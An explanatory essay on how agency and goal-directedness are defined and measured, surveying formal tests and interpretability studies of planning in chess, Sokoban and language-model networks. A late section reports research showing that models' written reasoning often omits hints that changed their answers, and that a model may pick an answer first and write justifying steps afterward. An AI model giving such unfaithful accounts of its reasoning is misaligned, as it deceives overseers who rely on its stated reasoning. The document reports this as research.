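*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes a device by its input-output mapping and an agent by the function it optimises. To choose between these stances, an observer uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device, based only on its behaviour. The paper illustrates the method with an object moving around a simple grid.

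As a simplified example, suppose an object moves through a maze of 100 squares, and at each step only one of four moves leads towards the exit. The object makes the right move ten times in a row. An agent that wants to reach the exit and picks the best move 90 per cent of the time would do this with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. An object moving at random would do it with probability 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million. The observation therefore favours an agent over random movement by about 366,000 to 1. If the observer didn't know in advance which of the 100 squares the agent might be aiming for, the ratio could fall to about 3,700 to 1, which is still strong evidence.

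But a device could follow the left wall instead of drifting. If the way out happens to run along that wall, this device would make all ten moves with certainty. The same ten moves then favour it over the agent by about 3 to 1, even if the observer knew the goal in advance. The result therefore depends on which devices and goals the observer considers and how likely each seemed beforehand. Orseau and colleagues use a prior that gives more weight to utility functions that a short computer program can express, which is a version of the simplicity reply.

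An observer can describe a thermostat as a device that switches on below 20 degrees or as an agent that keeps the room at 20 degrees. The descriptions are about equally simple and predict the same switching, so the method leaves the observer's odds that the thermostat is an agent roughly unchanged.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that describing a system by its goal cannot make the description much shorter whenever the system can behave in only a few ways. A thermostat that senses only "cold" or "warm" and can only switch on or off has four possible policies. Two bits are enough to specify any of them, so a description of the thermostat's goal cannot be much shorter.

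### Changing what the actions do

Kenton and colleagues also object to judging a system only by what it actually does. If a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe, its position looks like the best choice for stopping the water, but the rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

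They explain the test with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can try to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.3.

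An experimenter then changes one part of the set-up at a time and gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change. If the mouse now slips three times out of four, trying to go left gives it a 0.7 chance of cheese, so a mouse that wants cheese will switch. It will also switch if the cheese is usually on the left. If the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to respond to the ice, so its position matters to it only as a means of getting cheese. If its moves no longer affect its position, it has no reason to respond to where the cheese is either. The procedure therefore identifies the move as a decision and the cheese as its goal. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure works under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally.

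If someone replaces a thermostat's heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so by this test it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. Similarly, they conclude that when a system is trained by trial and error, the training process is an agent but the policy it produces generally is not, because the policy stays fixed after training.

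This is an unusual use of the word, since most people would call the designer an agent and the thermostat her product. But it does place the adapting where it happened, in the design process. It also resembles the argument that a lookup table's intelligence belongs to whoever filled it in.

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on this definition but also set conditions on what happens inside the system. A system with what they call functional agency must generate actions towards an objective, represent how its actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. A thermostat meets only the first condition. Its designers knew that heating warms a room, but the thermostat itself doesn't represent this. A robotic gripper meets all three if it models how its grip moves an object and adjusts when a finger becomes less responsive.

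### How much a goal helps to predict

MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness on a scale. Roughly, a system's score is how much better one can predict its actions by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

The example is another mouse, which sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. One first chooses a utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. For each possible level of success, one then constructs the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume nothing about the mouse except how well it does. Finally, one picks the policy that best predicts the mouse. Here, that policy goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8.

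The accuracy of a prediction is the average natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to what the mouse did. This is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50 for the chosen policy and ln 0.5 = −0.69 for a random guess. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable and scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, which is ln 2, or one bit.

A working thermostat scores as high as the perfect mouse. Suppose the room is too cold half the time and too warm the other half, and the goal is to move the temperature towards 20 degrees. The thermostat always makes the right choice of two, so it scores one bit per decision. Replacing the heater with a cooler would make every choice wrong, but the score would still be one bit. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a system that always does the worst thing for a goal is as predictable as one that always does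 the best, and suggest giving such systems a negative score if equal scores seem wrong. Even then, the score would change only because the heater had been replaced, whereas the result of Kenton's test depends on the thermostat staying the same.

The number of available options sets an upper limit on the score. MacDermott and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ score ≤ Σ log (number of options in each decision)

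where the sum runs over all the system's decisions. In bits, the limit is 1 for a single choice between two options, 2 for four options and 10 for 1,024. Ten successive choices between two options also have a limit of 10 bits. If a rock has only one thing it can do, its limit is log 1 = 0.

A system reaches the limit if it always takes the single best option or always takes the single worst. If several options are equally good, the best prediction spreads its probability evenly over them. The table shows the score for a single decision by a system that always chooses well.

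| Options available | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 good, 1 bad | 1 bit |
| 1 good, 3 equally bad | 2 bits |
| 2 equally good, 2 equally bad | 1 bit |
| 4 equally good | 0 bits |
| 1 good, 1,023 equally bad | 10 bits |

These scores match Yudkowsky's optimization power if each option leads to a different outcome. Duplicating every option leaves the score unchanged, so the measure avoids the problem of the two buses. But adding bad options raises the score. A planner that reliably avoids 1,023 flooded roads scores ten times as high as one that reliably avoids a single flooded road, though a one-line rule such as "take the dry road" would work for both.

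The score also depends on how broadly the goal is defined. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on systems that were already performing as well as possible in a simulated grid of 40 squares, with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the system off course. The score was 37.8 when one square counted as the goal and 16.8 when the goal region was three squares long. More ways of behaving would have succeeded with the larger goal, so success was weaker evidence that the system was aiming for it.

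### Comparison and the number of options

None of the four tests requires a system to compare options internally, and only one gives a higher score when there are more options.

| Test | Thermostat | Comparison inside the system | Role of the number of available options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett's intentional stance | A very simple case | Not required | None directly |
| Orseau and colleagues | Undecided | Not required | With more options, the same success is stronger evidence against chance |
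| Kenton and colleagues | Not an agent without its designers | Not required | At least two, so that the policy can change |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Highest possible score for a choice of two | Not required | Sets the upper limit |

Dennett's, Orseau's and MacDermott's tests depend only on behaviour, so they would give the same result for a maze-running program that searched for the exit and a lookup table that reproduced the program's moves.

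Kenton's test comes closer to detecting comparison, since a program that predicts the results of its actions will often adapt when those results change. But a system can also adapt without comparing. Suppose a robot can press two buttons, only one of which releases a battery. It keeps pressing one button until that stops working, then switches to the other. If someone swaps what the buttons do, the robot fails once and then presses the right one, so it passes the test without scoring either button.

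Conversely, a system can compare options without adapting to changes in its environment. A route planner whose stored map and travel times never change still scores three roads every morning, but no change to the real roads would alter its choice. It would pass the causal test if the experimenter updated its records after each change, but then one has to decide whether the update gives the planner new information or makes it a different system.

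In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat the freedom to choose between a set of options as a separate requirement for agency, and one that comes in degrees. A thermostat can choose only how much heat to produce, while most people can choose from a wide range of physical and verbal actions. They still consider adaptation more important, and they count the options available to a system, so their view does not support a threshold based on how many options it evaluates.

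### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

The tests give different results for the thermostat partly because they rest on different assumptions about what to measure. Abel and colleagues argue that no test can avoid such assumptions, because whether a system is an agent always depends on a reference frame, a set of choices the observer makes beforehand. They start from a version of Barandiaran's conditions, divided into four properties, and argue that each depends on such a choice.

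The first property is that an agent has a boundary. The boundary around a person using a stick could include the stick or leave it out, and the boundary around a thermostat could include the heater or leave it out. This choice can change the result of Kenton's test, since the thermostat fails alone but passes when the boundary includes its designers.

An agent must also be the source of its own actions. Abel and colleagues point out, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, that a causal test can establish this only relative to the variables in the causal model. One of Kenton and colleagues' examples is a learning system in which one part chooses actions and another estimates their value. This system contains two agents under a detailed model but only one under a coarser model.

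The third property is having a goal, and here Abel and colleagues use the triviality argument. We can describe a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill, and a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as having the goal of doing so. To separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones, we need a further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness for prediction, and the choice of principle is part of the frame.

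Finally, an agent must adapt what it does in pursuit of its goal. A thermostat adapts if any change in its output counts, because it switches on when the room gets cold, but not if its *rule* has to change. Similarly, one could say that the robot with two buttons changed its policy when the buttons changed places, or that it kept its policy of staying with whatever works.

The argument about goals is the most damaging to a test that works from outside, because no amount of observation can rule out every goal invented to fit the behaviour. The argument about boundaries is weaker, because asking about the thermostat alone is a different question from asking about the thermostat with its designers, so it is unsurprising that the answers differ. Abel and colleagues accept that the boundary property may seem different in kind from the others.

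Even if agency depends on the reference frame, some frames may be better than others. The speed of a passenger on a train depends on whether one measures it from the train or the platform, but anyone who uses the same frame gets the same answer, and for many purposes one frame is clearly more convenient. Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary but suggest selecting frames by how well they predict or explain. They have not yet defined a reference frame mathematically, so their claim remains a philosophical argument.

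### Goals in the observer's model

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) make a similar argument against measures like MacDermott's in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They hold that such a measure shows how well an observer's model fits a system rather than an objective property of the system.

If a mouse is looking for cheese and there is none, every path is equally good, so an observer cannot tell whether the mouse is searching or wandering at random. Similarly, if a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, an observer cannot tell whether it was trying to get there.

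In both cases the score is zero whatever the mouse does. This makes sense if the score measures evidence, and MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goals. But a hungry mouse in an empty maze surely wants cheese. We therefore cannot use the score to tell whether a system has a goal when nothing it does would make a difference. The route planner with the cut steering cable also scores zero for any goal about the car's position.

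A more general difficulty is deciding exactly what the goal is. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, something to eat, or to stop another mouse from having it. It would make the same run in each case. Experiments such as replacing the cheese with bread could distinguish some of these goals, but there is always a more specific goal that the experiments so far have not excluded. Rajcic and Søgaard add that the models behind these measures assume a single agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become impractical.

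They do not think looking inside the system would solve the problem, partly because different systems may pursue the same goal with quite different internal mechanisms. They recommend watching how behaviour develops in realistic simulations, without trying to identify goals.

Their examples show that behaviour often fits several goals, but some goals describe it better than others. "The mouse wants cheese" predicts that the mouse will turn round when someone moves the cheese, and "the mouse wants to go left" does not. An observer chooses which hypotheses to test but not how the mouse responds. This argument is close to Dennett's answer to the Martians. It may be enough for predicting a system, but it leaves open whether the system *really* has the goal or only behaves as if it did.

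### Do an agent's rules have to change?

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* rejects frame dependence in a footnote because agency would then not be an objective feature of a system. This is a reason to dislike the idea, but it does not show that the idea is false. The paper instead proposes an objective condition based on how a system transforms the information it receives.

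It distinguishes three classes of system. A Class I system has no memory and only passes its input on, perhaps larger or smaller and with some noise, so that one could recover the input from the output. A Class II system can transform the input beyond recovery and may have a memory, but it follows a fixed rule. In a Class III system, the rule itself changes in response to what the system has done:

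R*ₜ* = T*ₜ*[I*ₜ*] + noise, T*ₜ*₊₁ = G(T*ₜ*, R*ₜ*)

Here I*ₜ* is the input at time *t*, R*ₜ* is the response, T*ₜ* is the current rule and G is how the rule changes. According to the paper, being in Class III is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be an agent.

The researchers simulated one system of each kind. The Class II system was a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has received before. For Class III, they added a mechanism that slowly adjusts the memristor's sensitivity in response to its recent activity. They measured how strongly each system responded to its input over successive four-second windows. The ordinary memristor's response settled at a constant strength, while the adjustable one's kept changing.

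The paper's treatment of thermostats is confusing. It puts "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" in Class II, although "bang-bang" is the engineering term for on/off control. An on/off thermostat also seems to fail the definition of Class I, because one cannot tell the temperature from the heating being on; the room might be at 15 degrees or at 19. The switch in the simulated thermostat flips at fixed intervals regardless of its input, so it behaves more like a timer.

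A deeper problem is that the difference between Class II and Class III depends on how one describes a system. Suppose a thermostat lowers its target by half a degree whenever the heating has run for an hour. One could say that its rule changes from "heat below 20 degrees" to "heat below 19.5 degrees", which puts it in Class III. One could also say that it always follows the same rule, which is to heat the room when it is colder than a stored number and to lower that number after an hour of heating. The number is then part of the thermostat's memory, and the thermostat belongs in Class II. Any system that fits the equations above can also be described as Class II, because G never changes and one can treat T*ₜ* as part of the system's memory. The measurements show that one memristor's response drifts and the other's does not, but one has to decide in advance that a slow drift counts as a change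 of rule. Abel and colleagues call this kind of choice part of the frame.

The paper also gives little reason to think that an agent's rules must change. If a chess program's rule is its code, a program with fixed code would belong in Class II and could not be an agent, however many moves it compared. The adjustable memristor meets the requirement that its rules change, although it compares nothing.

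## Do neural networks and language models weigh alternatives?

An engineer can read a chess program's code to find out whether it compares moves. This doesn't work for a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. No line of code lists the network's options or scores them, so researchers have to run experiments to find out whether it compares options.

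A language model's answer could involve weighing alternatives in several ways. These models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose someone asks a model which of three roads to take to the station. The model might compare the roads during the single pass through the network that calculates one token. It might compare them in writing, by discussing each road before it answers. Other software might run the model several times and pick one of the answers. Even if none of this happens, the model scores every possible next token, which looks like a comparison.

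### A probability for every token

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens assigns a probability to every token in it each time it produces one. After "The best way to the station is the", it might give "motorway" 0.5 and "ring" 0.3. If assigning a probability to a token counted as evaluating an option, the model would weigh 100,000 alternatives for each token it produced and pass almost any numerical threshold for agency.

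But these probabilities do not measure how good each option would be. A model first learns to predict the next token in existing text, so 0.5 for "motorway" means roughly that such sentences continue this way half the time. A network trained to predict beginners' chess moves would give high probabilities to blunders. Most tokens are not courses of action either, since "Take", "The" and "I" could all begin answers that recommend the same road.

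After initial training, developers also train language models to make highly rated answers more probable, so the probabilities come to reflect those ratings. An answer may then have a high probability because the network stored the result of earlier comparisons, like an entry in a lookup table, or because it predicted the answer's consequences when computing the probability. The probability alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

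The definition offered in reply to Salamon does not require an agent to predict consequences, so someone who accepts it might still call the model an agent. But it requires the agent to pick the best output, and many programs draw the next token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities.

### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on two different chess tasks, predicting which move a strong player would choose and predicting how well each move would turn out. They had Stockfish rate every legal move in positions from 10 million games, which took about 8,864 days of computation. The table compares three small networks, each with 9 million weights.

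| Network | What it predicts | How the program chooses a move | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-value | The chance of winning after a given move | Runs the network once for each legal move and takes the highest score | 83.3% | 63.0% |
| State-value | The chance of winning from a given position | Scores the position after each legal move and takes the one that is worst for the opponent | 77.5% | 58.5% |
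| Behavioural cloning | The move Stockfish would choose | Runs the network once and takes the most probable move | 65.7% | 56.7% |

A larger action-value network, with 270 million weights, reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. Ruoss and colleagues say that it uses no explicit search, because it never explores sequences of future moves. The program still weighs alternatives in the full sense, because it predicts the result of every legal move, about 30 per position on average, and plays the best one. The network evaluates only one move at a time, and a simple loop outside it compares the results.

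Behavioural cloning has no such loop. The network predicts the probability that Stockfish would choose each move, much as a language model assigns probabilities to tokens. It scored lower than the action-value network, but that network had far more training data. When Ruoss and colleagues gave all three networks equal amounts, the results largely confirmed that the extra data explained the lead, so the lower scores don't show that comparing moves leads to better play.

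The action-value program also had trouble when several moves were winning. In one game, it could have forced checkmate in three moves but chose a line that took five, because it gave both a 100 per cent chance of winning. It has no record of its earlier moves, so it could switch between winning plans without finishing any of them. Ruoss and colleagues therefore added a rule that if both the program and Stockfish score the top five moves above 99 per cent, Stockfish chooses among them.

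### Looking ahead within one pass

A network that runs only once per move could still compare moves internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in Leela Chess Zero. Leela normally combines a network with tree search, but they studied the network alone, which takes a position and gives a probability for every legal move. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't.

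Their main method was activation patching. Activations are the numbers a network calculates between its input and its output, and Leela's network has a separate set for each of the 64 squares. The researchers ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board where a different move was best. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run and measured how much the probability of the correct move fell.

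In one of their examples, White moves a knight to g6, Black captures it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Patching h4, where White's second move ends, has an unusually large effect on whether the network plays the knight move. Across the puzzles, patching the corresponding square in one of the middle layers lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55. Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads information from activations. It identified the player's best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy.

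This is good evidence that the network looks ahead, but not that it compares alternatives. Each puzzle had a single winning move, and the tests followed the best line from that move. A network could pass them by working out one promising line without considering any others.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, came closer to testing whether a network compares alternatives. He selected 609 puzzles with two nearly equal lines of play, each of which the network chose about half the time. Patching the square of one line's first move made the other line more likely. This is unsurprising, since the probabilities must add up to one and lowering one raises the total of the rest. But patching the square of a line's third move often had the same effect, so the choice between two first moves depended partly on what would follow from one of them.

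Cruz also studied a component that carries information from a later move's square back to the first move's square. When a position had two lines of play, the component seemed to do this separately for each, as one would expect if the network assessed the lines independently and compared them only in its final probabilities. Cruz acknowledges that he cannot tell planning from sophisticated pattern matching. For example, the network might have learned to favour any first move that prepares a familiar checkmating pattern, without working out whether the checkmate would happen.

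Even when a network looks ahead, the look-ahead may not determine its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner's tests on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", to find out whether look-ahead fails on them or works normally and is overridden. According to its subtitle, "learned priors override look-ahead".

### Two routes for one box

The most detailed evidence of comparison comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a type of network that learns the game by trial and error. It is not given a separate model for predicting the effects of its moves, but it performs several rounds of calculation before each one.

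Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that to count as planning, such a network must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be guided by them when it acts. To test whether the network forms plans, they trained probes on its activations to predict, for each square, whether the player would step onto it, whether a box would leave it, and in which direction. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

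For the third condition, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They changed the network's activations to erase the short route from its plan and suggest the start of the long one. When the routes were for the player, the network took the long one in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on which layer they changed, compared with 28 to 34 per cent after random changes of similar size. When the routes were for a box, the figures were 56 to 81 per cent, and 4 to 32 per cent after random changes.

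The represented plan therefore guides the network's behaviour, but this doesn't show that the network compared the two routes. If the motorway is erased from a driver's map, she will take another road whether or not she had compared the two. The evidence for the second condition, evaluation, is weaker. Bush and colleagues present examples in which the network appears to plan a simple route, find that it is blocked and replace it with a longer one. The plans also improved when the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, giving the network 15 more rounds of calculation.

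Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a similar network gains time this way on its own. At the start of a level, it sometimes moves the player in circles while its plan improves.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of such a network, which helped explain how it chooses between routes. Parts of the network, which they call path channels, each represent one direction of movement. A high activation at a square means a box or the player will leave that square in that direction. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a route and erase it.

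The researchers built a level in which a box could reach its target equally well by going right then down or down then right. At first both routes had similar activations. Connections between the channels then let the slightly stronger route suppress the other within two steps, much as a program takes the higher of two scores. When they removed these connections, both routes stayed active. They found the same mechanism in four other networks they had trained separately.

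This is close to weighing alternatives, because the network represents two options at once and acts on the stronger. It is less clear what the strength measures. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, so a score for a route should fall as the route gets longer, but the activations do not. The network favors short routes because they grow to full length first and then suppress the others, which is more like a race than a comparison of lengths. The researchers were able to use this to make the network choose the longer of two routes.

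Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that they have found an agent that optimises internally, as Hubinger and colleagues define it. That definition requires an explicitly represented objective, so the conclusion depends on accepting the activations as such a representation. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that the activations differ from a standard value function. Their test involved only two competing routes, so it does not show how many a network can compare at once.

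### Choosing a rhyme

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, produces its answers, and found something similar when the model wrote verse. In one example, given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The second line had to make sense and rhyme with "grab it". According to Anthropic, the researchers first guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought.

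Before it began the line, the model had candidates for the last word. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that when researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit" in the model's activations, the line ended with "habit", the next-ranked candidate. When they suppressed the representation of words that rhyme with "it", the line ended with "jaguar".

Suppressing "rabbit" removes an option, and the model picks another word that meets the same requirements. Suppressing the rhyme instead changes the criteria, and the model picks an animal that can be hungry but doesn't rhyme. A route planner would behave the same way if someone deleted a road from its map or stopped it from counting travel time.

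However, "rabbit" may have been the strongest candidate simply because the word often occurs near "carrot". The model need not have evaluated a line ending in "habit" and rated it worse. The experiment shows that the model represents a future word and writes towards it, and suggests that a second word was available, but it does not show how the model ranked the two.

Researchers have since looked for planning in other language models and found less of it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require a plan both to cause a particular word to appear later and to shape the words before it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first. Among Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, the larger ones were better at this kind of planning. When completing rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the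 large ones seldom planned far ahead.

A model can also contain information about a later word without using it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion hold information suitable for planning the next line at a line break, but rely on the last word before the break when they write that line. Someone who found only the information at the line break could wrongly conclude that the models were following a plan stored there.

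In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), researchers predicted later tokens from the activations of a Llama model and a Qwen model. The predictions were much less accurate for tokens further ahead, but improved as the models produced more text. The models may therefore start with little of a plan and develop it as they write. Neither result shows whether they consider a second plan and reject it.

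### A language model in a maze

Choosing a route is closer to the usual idea of weighing actions than choosing a word is. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the open-weight OpenAI model GPT-OSS-20B on square grids 7 to 15 cells wide. The model saw the whole grid as text, reasoned briefly in writing and chose one move at a time. The researchers compared its moves with those of A*, a standard route-finding algorithm.

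On the smallest grids, 97.3 per cent of the model's moves were optimal, compared with 78.7 per cent on the largest. Walls made more difference than grid size. Every move was optimal on grids without walls, but only two thirds were optimal in full mazes. A perfect score on an open grid doesn't require comparing routes, since the rule "move towards the goal" is enough. Rotating or reflecting the grids made no significant difference to the model's performance.

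A useless key did affect the model's moves. On grids where a key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards it. When two routes were equally short and one contained a key, the model collected the key 67 per cent of the time. The model had been prompted to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, so something besides the number of steps influenced its choices. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with goals, perhaps from texts about games.

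They then looked for an internal map. A probe of the model's activations before it began to reason could identify what was in each cell about 70 per cent of the time. The decoded maps placed the model and the goal in roughly the right area but recorded walls poorly. A simpler, linear probe was right only 39 per cent of the time.

Between 42 and 74 per cent of the model's non-optimal moves, depending on grid size, would have been optimal if the decoded map had been correct. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that many of the model's errors came from an inaccurate map and not from a lack of goal-directedness. But some of these moves could fit the decoded map by accident. In open space, two of the four directions usually lead towards the goal, so a given move will often look sensible even on a wrong map.

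A second probe predicted the model's next ten moves from its activations. It got the first move right 40 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 54 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. It got all of the first four moves right 13 per cent of the time before reasoning and 9 per cent afterwards, compared with 0.4 per cent for guessing. Beyond about eight moves, it almost never got the whole sequence right. The activations therefore contain some information about the model's coming moves, and reasoning seems to emphasise the next move at the expense of later ones.

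The model did much worse when parts of the grid stayed hidden until it came near them. It retraced its steps unnecessarily, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. A stronger model, GPT-5.1-Thinking, made the same mistakes except for walking into walls. Both models' written reasoning focused on the current position and usually ignored earlier moves. Arghal and colleagues left these grids out of the main study because they could not tell whether a mistake came from a lack of ability or from a different goal.

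### Does the written reasoning decide the answer?

A model that writes "The motorway takes 40 minutes, the ring road 35 and the back road 38, so take the ring road" may have weighed the three options, or it may have chosen the ring road first and written the comparison to justify it. In one of Anthropic's mathematical examples, the model picks the final number and then writes steps that lead to it. A reader of *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's announcement of the research on rhymes, pointed out that this resembles how the model writes a couplet, picking the last word and then writing a line that leads to it.

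In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' written reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with added hints, such as a remark that an expert favoured a particular answer. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The rest of the time, the written reasoning discussed the answers without mentioning the hint that had changed the model's choice.

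The listed options may still matter despite this result. The hint may have changed how the model judged each answer, in which case the model still compared them, but with a bias that did not appear in its written text. The text also matters more for some tasks than for others. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that when a problem is too hard for a model to solve without writing, the model has to do part of the calculation in the text.

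The grid experiments are consistent with this. The probe predicted the next move correctly 40 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 54 per cent of the time afterwards, which suggests that the reasoning helped to settle the move. But after reasoning, the model gives its chosen move a probability close to 1, so the probe often fails to detect a choice that is already made. The accuracy before reasoning may therefore also understate how far the model had already decided.

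Because those probabilities were close to 1, Arghal and colleagues could not use them to measure the model's uncertainty, and instead counted how often it made each move over repeated runs. Token scores are also poor evidence of whether a model that reasons first compared alternatives, because if it did weigh several moves, it had finished before it scored the token for its answer.

A more direct test is to edit the reasoning. In the example with three roads, a researcher could change the ring road's time from 35 minutes to 45 and let the model continue. If it recommends the back road, the written figures affect its choice. If it still recommends the ring road, the written comparison probably did not determine the answer, although the model might instead have detected the false figure and not used it.

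### Many samples and one answer

Software around a model can compare options even if the model does not. In best-of-*n* sampling, a program runs the model several times on the same question, uses a second model or a test to score each answer, and returns the answer with the highest score. With eight samples, the whole system evaluates eight options, but each run produces its answer without information about the others. If the scorer also receives only one answer at a time, the comparison happens only in a line of ordinary code that picks the highest score, as in the chess program with the action-value network.

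Some programs instead return the most common answer. If five of eight samples recommend the ring road, the program recommends it. It compares the answers by how often they occur, but does not predict how long the trip will take.

Tree search also explores what might follow from each option. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) describes a tree search in which a language model supplies the evaluations. When the search ends, the program plays the move it has explored most often and uses the estimated values only to break ties. If it has explored one move 60 times, with an average value of 0.58, and another 5 times, with an average of 0.70, it plays the first. This rule helps guard against the optimizer's curse.

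If comparison is sufficient for agency, the assembly is an agent even if the model inside it is not. An operator could then turn a non-agent into an agent by raising the number of samples from one to two, without changing the model. That is as hard to believe as the idea that a database becomes an agent when someone leaves the word EXPLAIN out of a query.

If agency requires comparing options, the assembly of model and software meets that condition, but the model itself meets it only if it also compares options within a pass or in writing. Whether the assembly is an agent therefore doesn't determine whether the model is one. Suppose a committee picks the best of eight essays whose writers never saw each other's work. Only the committee has compared the essays, but the writers are still agents. Similarly, a model might be an agent because of what it does in each run, whatever the software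 then does with its answers.

### What the experiments can establish

Reading the code is enough to show that the surrounding software compares answers. Evidence about the network itself has to come from its behaviour, its activations or the text it writes, and none of these is conclusive.

Good behaviour shows that a system chooses well, but a fixed rule or a lookup table could produce the same moves. A probe can show that a network holds information about a future move, provided the probe is not computing the move itself. Bush and colleagues checked for this by giving the same kind of probe only the picture of the board, and it did much worse. Arghal and colleagues made their probe predict all ten moves at once, so that it could not base later predictions on earlier ones.

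These probes are also limited as evidence that a system compares alternatives. Researchers usually train them on the moves the system went on to make, so they learn to detect the chosen plan. To find a rejected alternative, researchers must either detect a plan before the system replaces it, as in the Sokoban examples, or set up two equally good options, as Cruz did.

Changing a network's activations can show that it uses the information it holds, whereas probing them cannot. Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier probes for Sokoban had picked up activations that merely accompanied the plan. Their attempts to change the network's next move succeeded 21 per cent of the time when they used the probe for the player's movements, and 53 per cent when they changed the path channels for those movements. Arghal and colleagues did not change any activations, so they do not know whether GPT-OSS-20B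 uses the maps and plans they decoded.

If weakening one option makes a network choose another, as with the rhymes and the two lines of play in chess, the network's choice depends on how strongly it represents each. Weakening an option is like overwriting a score in the route planner's memory, and it does not show whether the option's strength comes from predicting consequences or from habit. A researcher could test this by changing what an option leads to, for example by placing a new wall across one of two routes, and checking whether that route's activation falls before the network changes its choice. Bush and colleagues show Sokoban levels in which walls appear and disappear and the network revises its plan, but these are individual examples, not a measured success rate.

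Failing to find a comparison is weaker evidence than finding one, because patching one square or component at a time can miss a calculation spread over many. In Leela, for example, probes could decode the opponent's replies from the activations, although patching the squares of those replies had little effect.

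## Does agency begin at a threshold or come in degrees?

A Sokoban network that holds two routes at once, with the stronger one suppressing the other, does much of what weighing alternatives involves, but it is unclear whether it scores the routes by a criterion. Under a yes-or-no test, such a network must count as either an agent or not an agent. Many writers on artificial agents instead ask how far a system has each of several abilities, and comparing options is only part of what they look for. Others divide agents into a few types and treat comparison as a step from one type to the next.

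### Comparison as one ability among several

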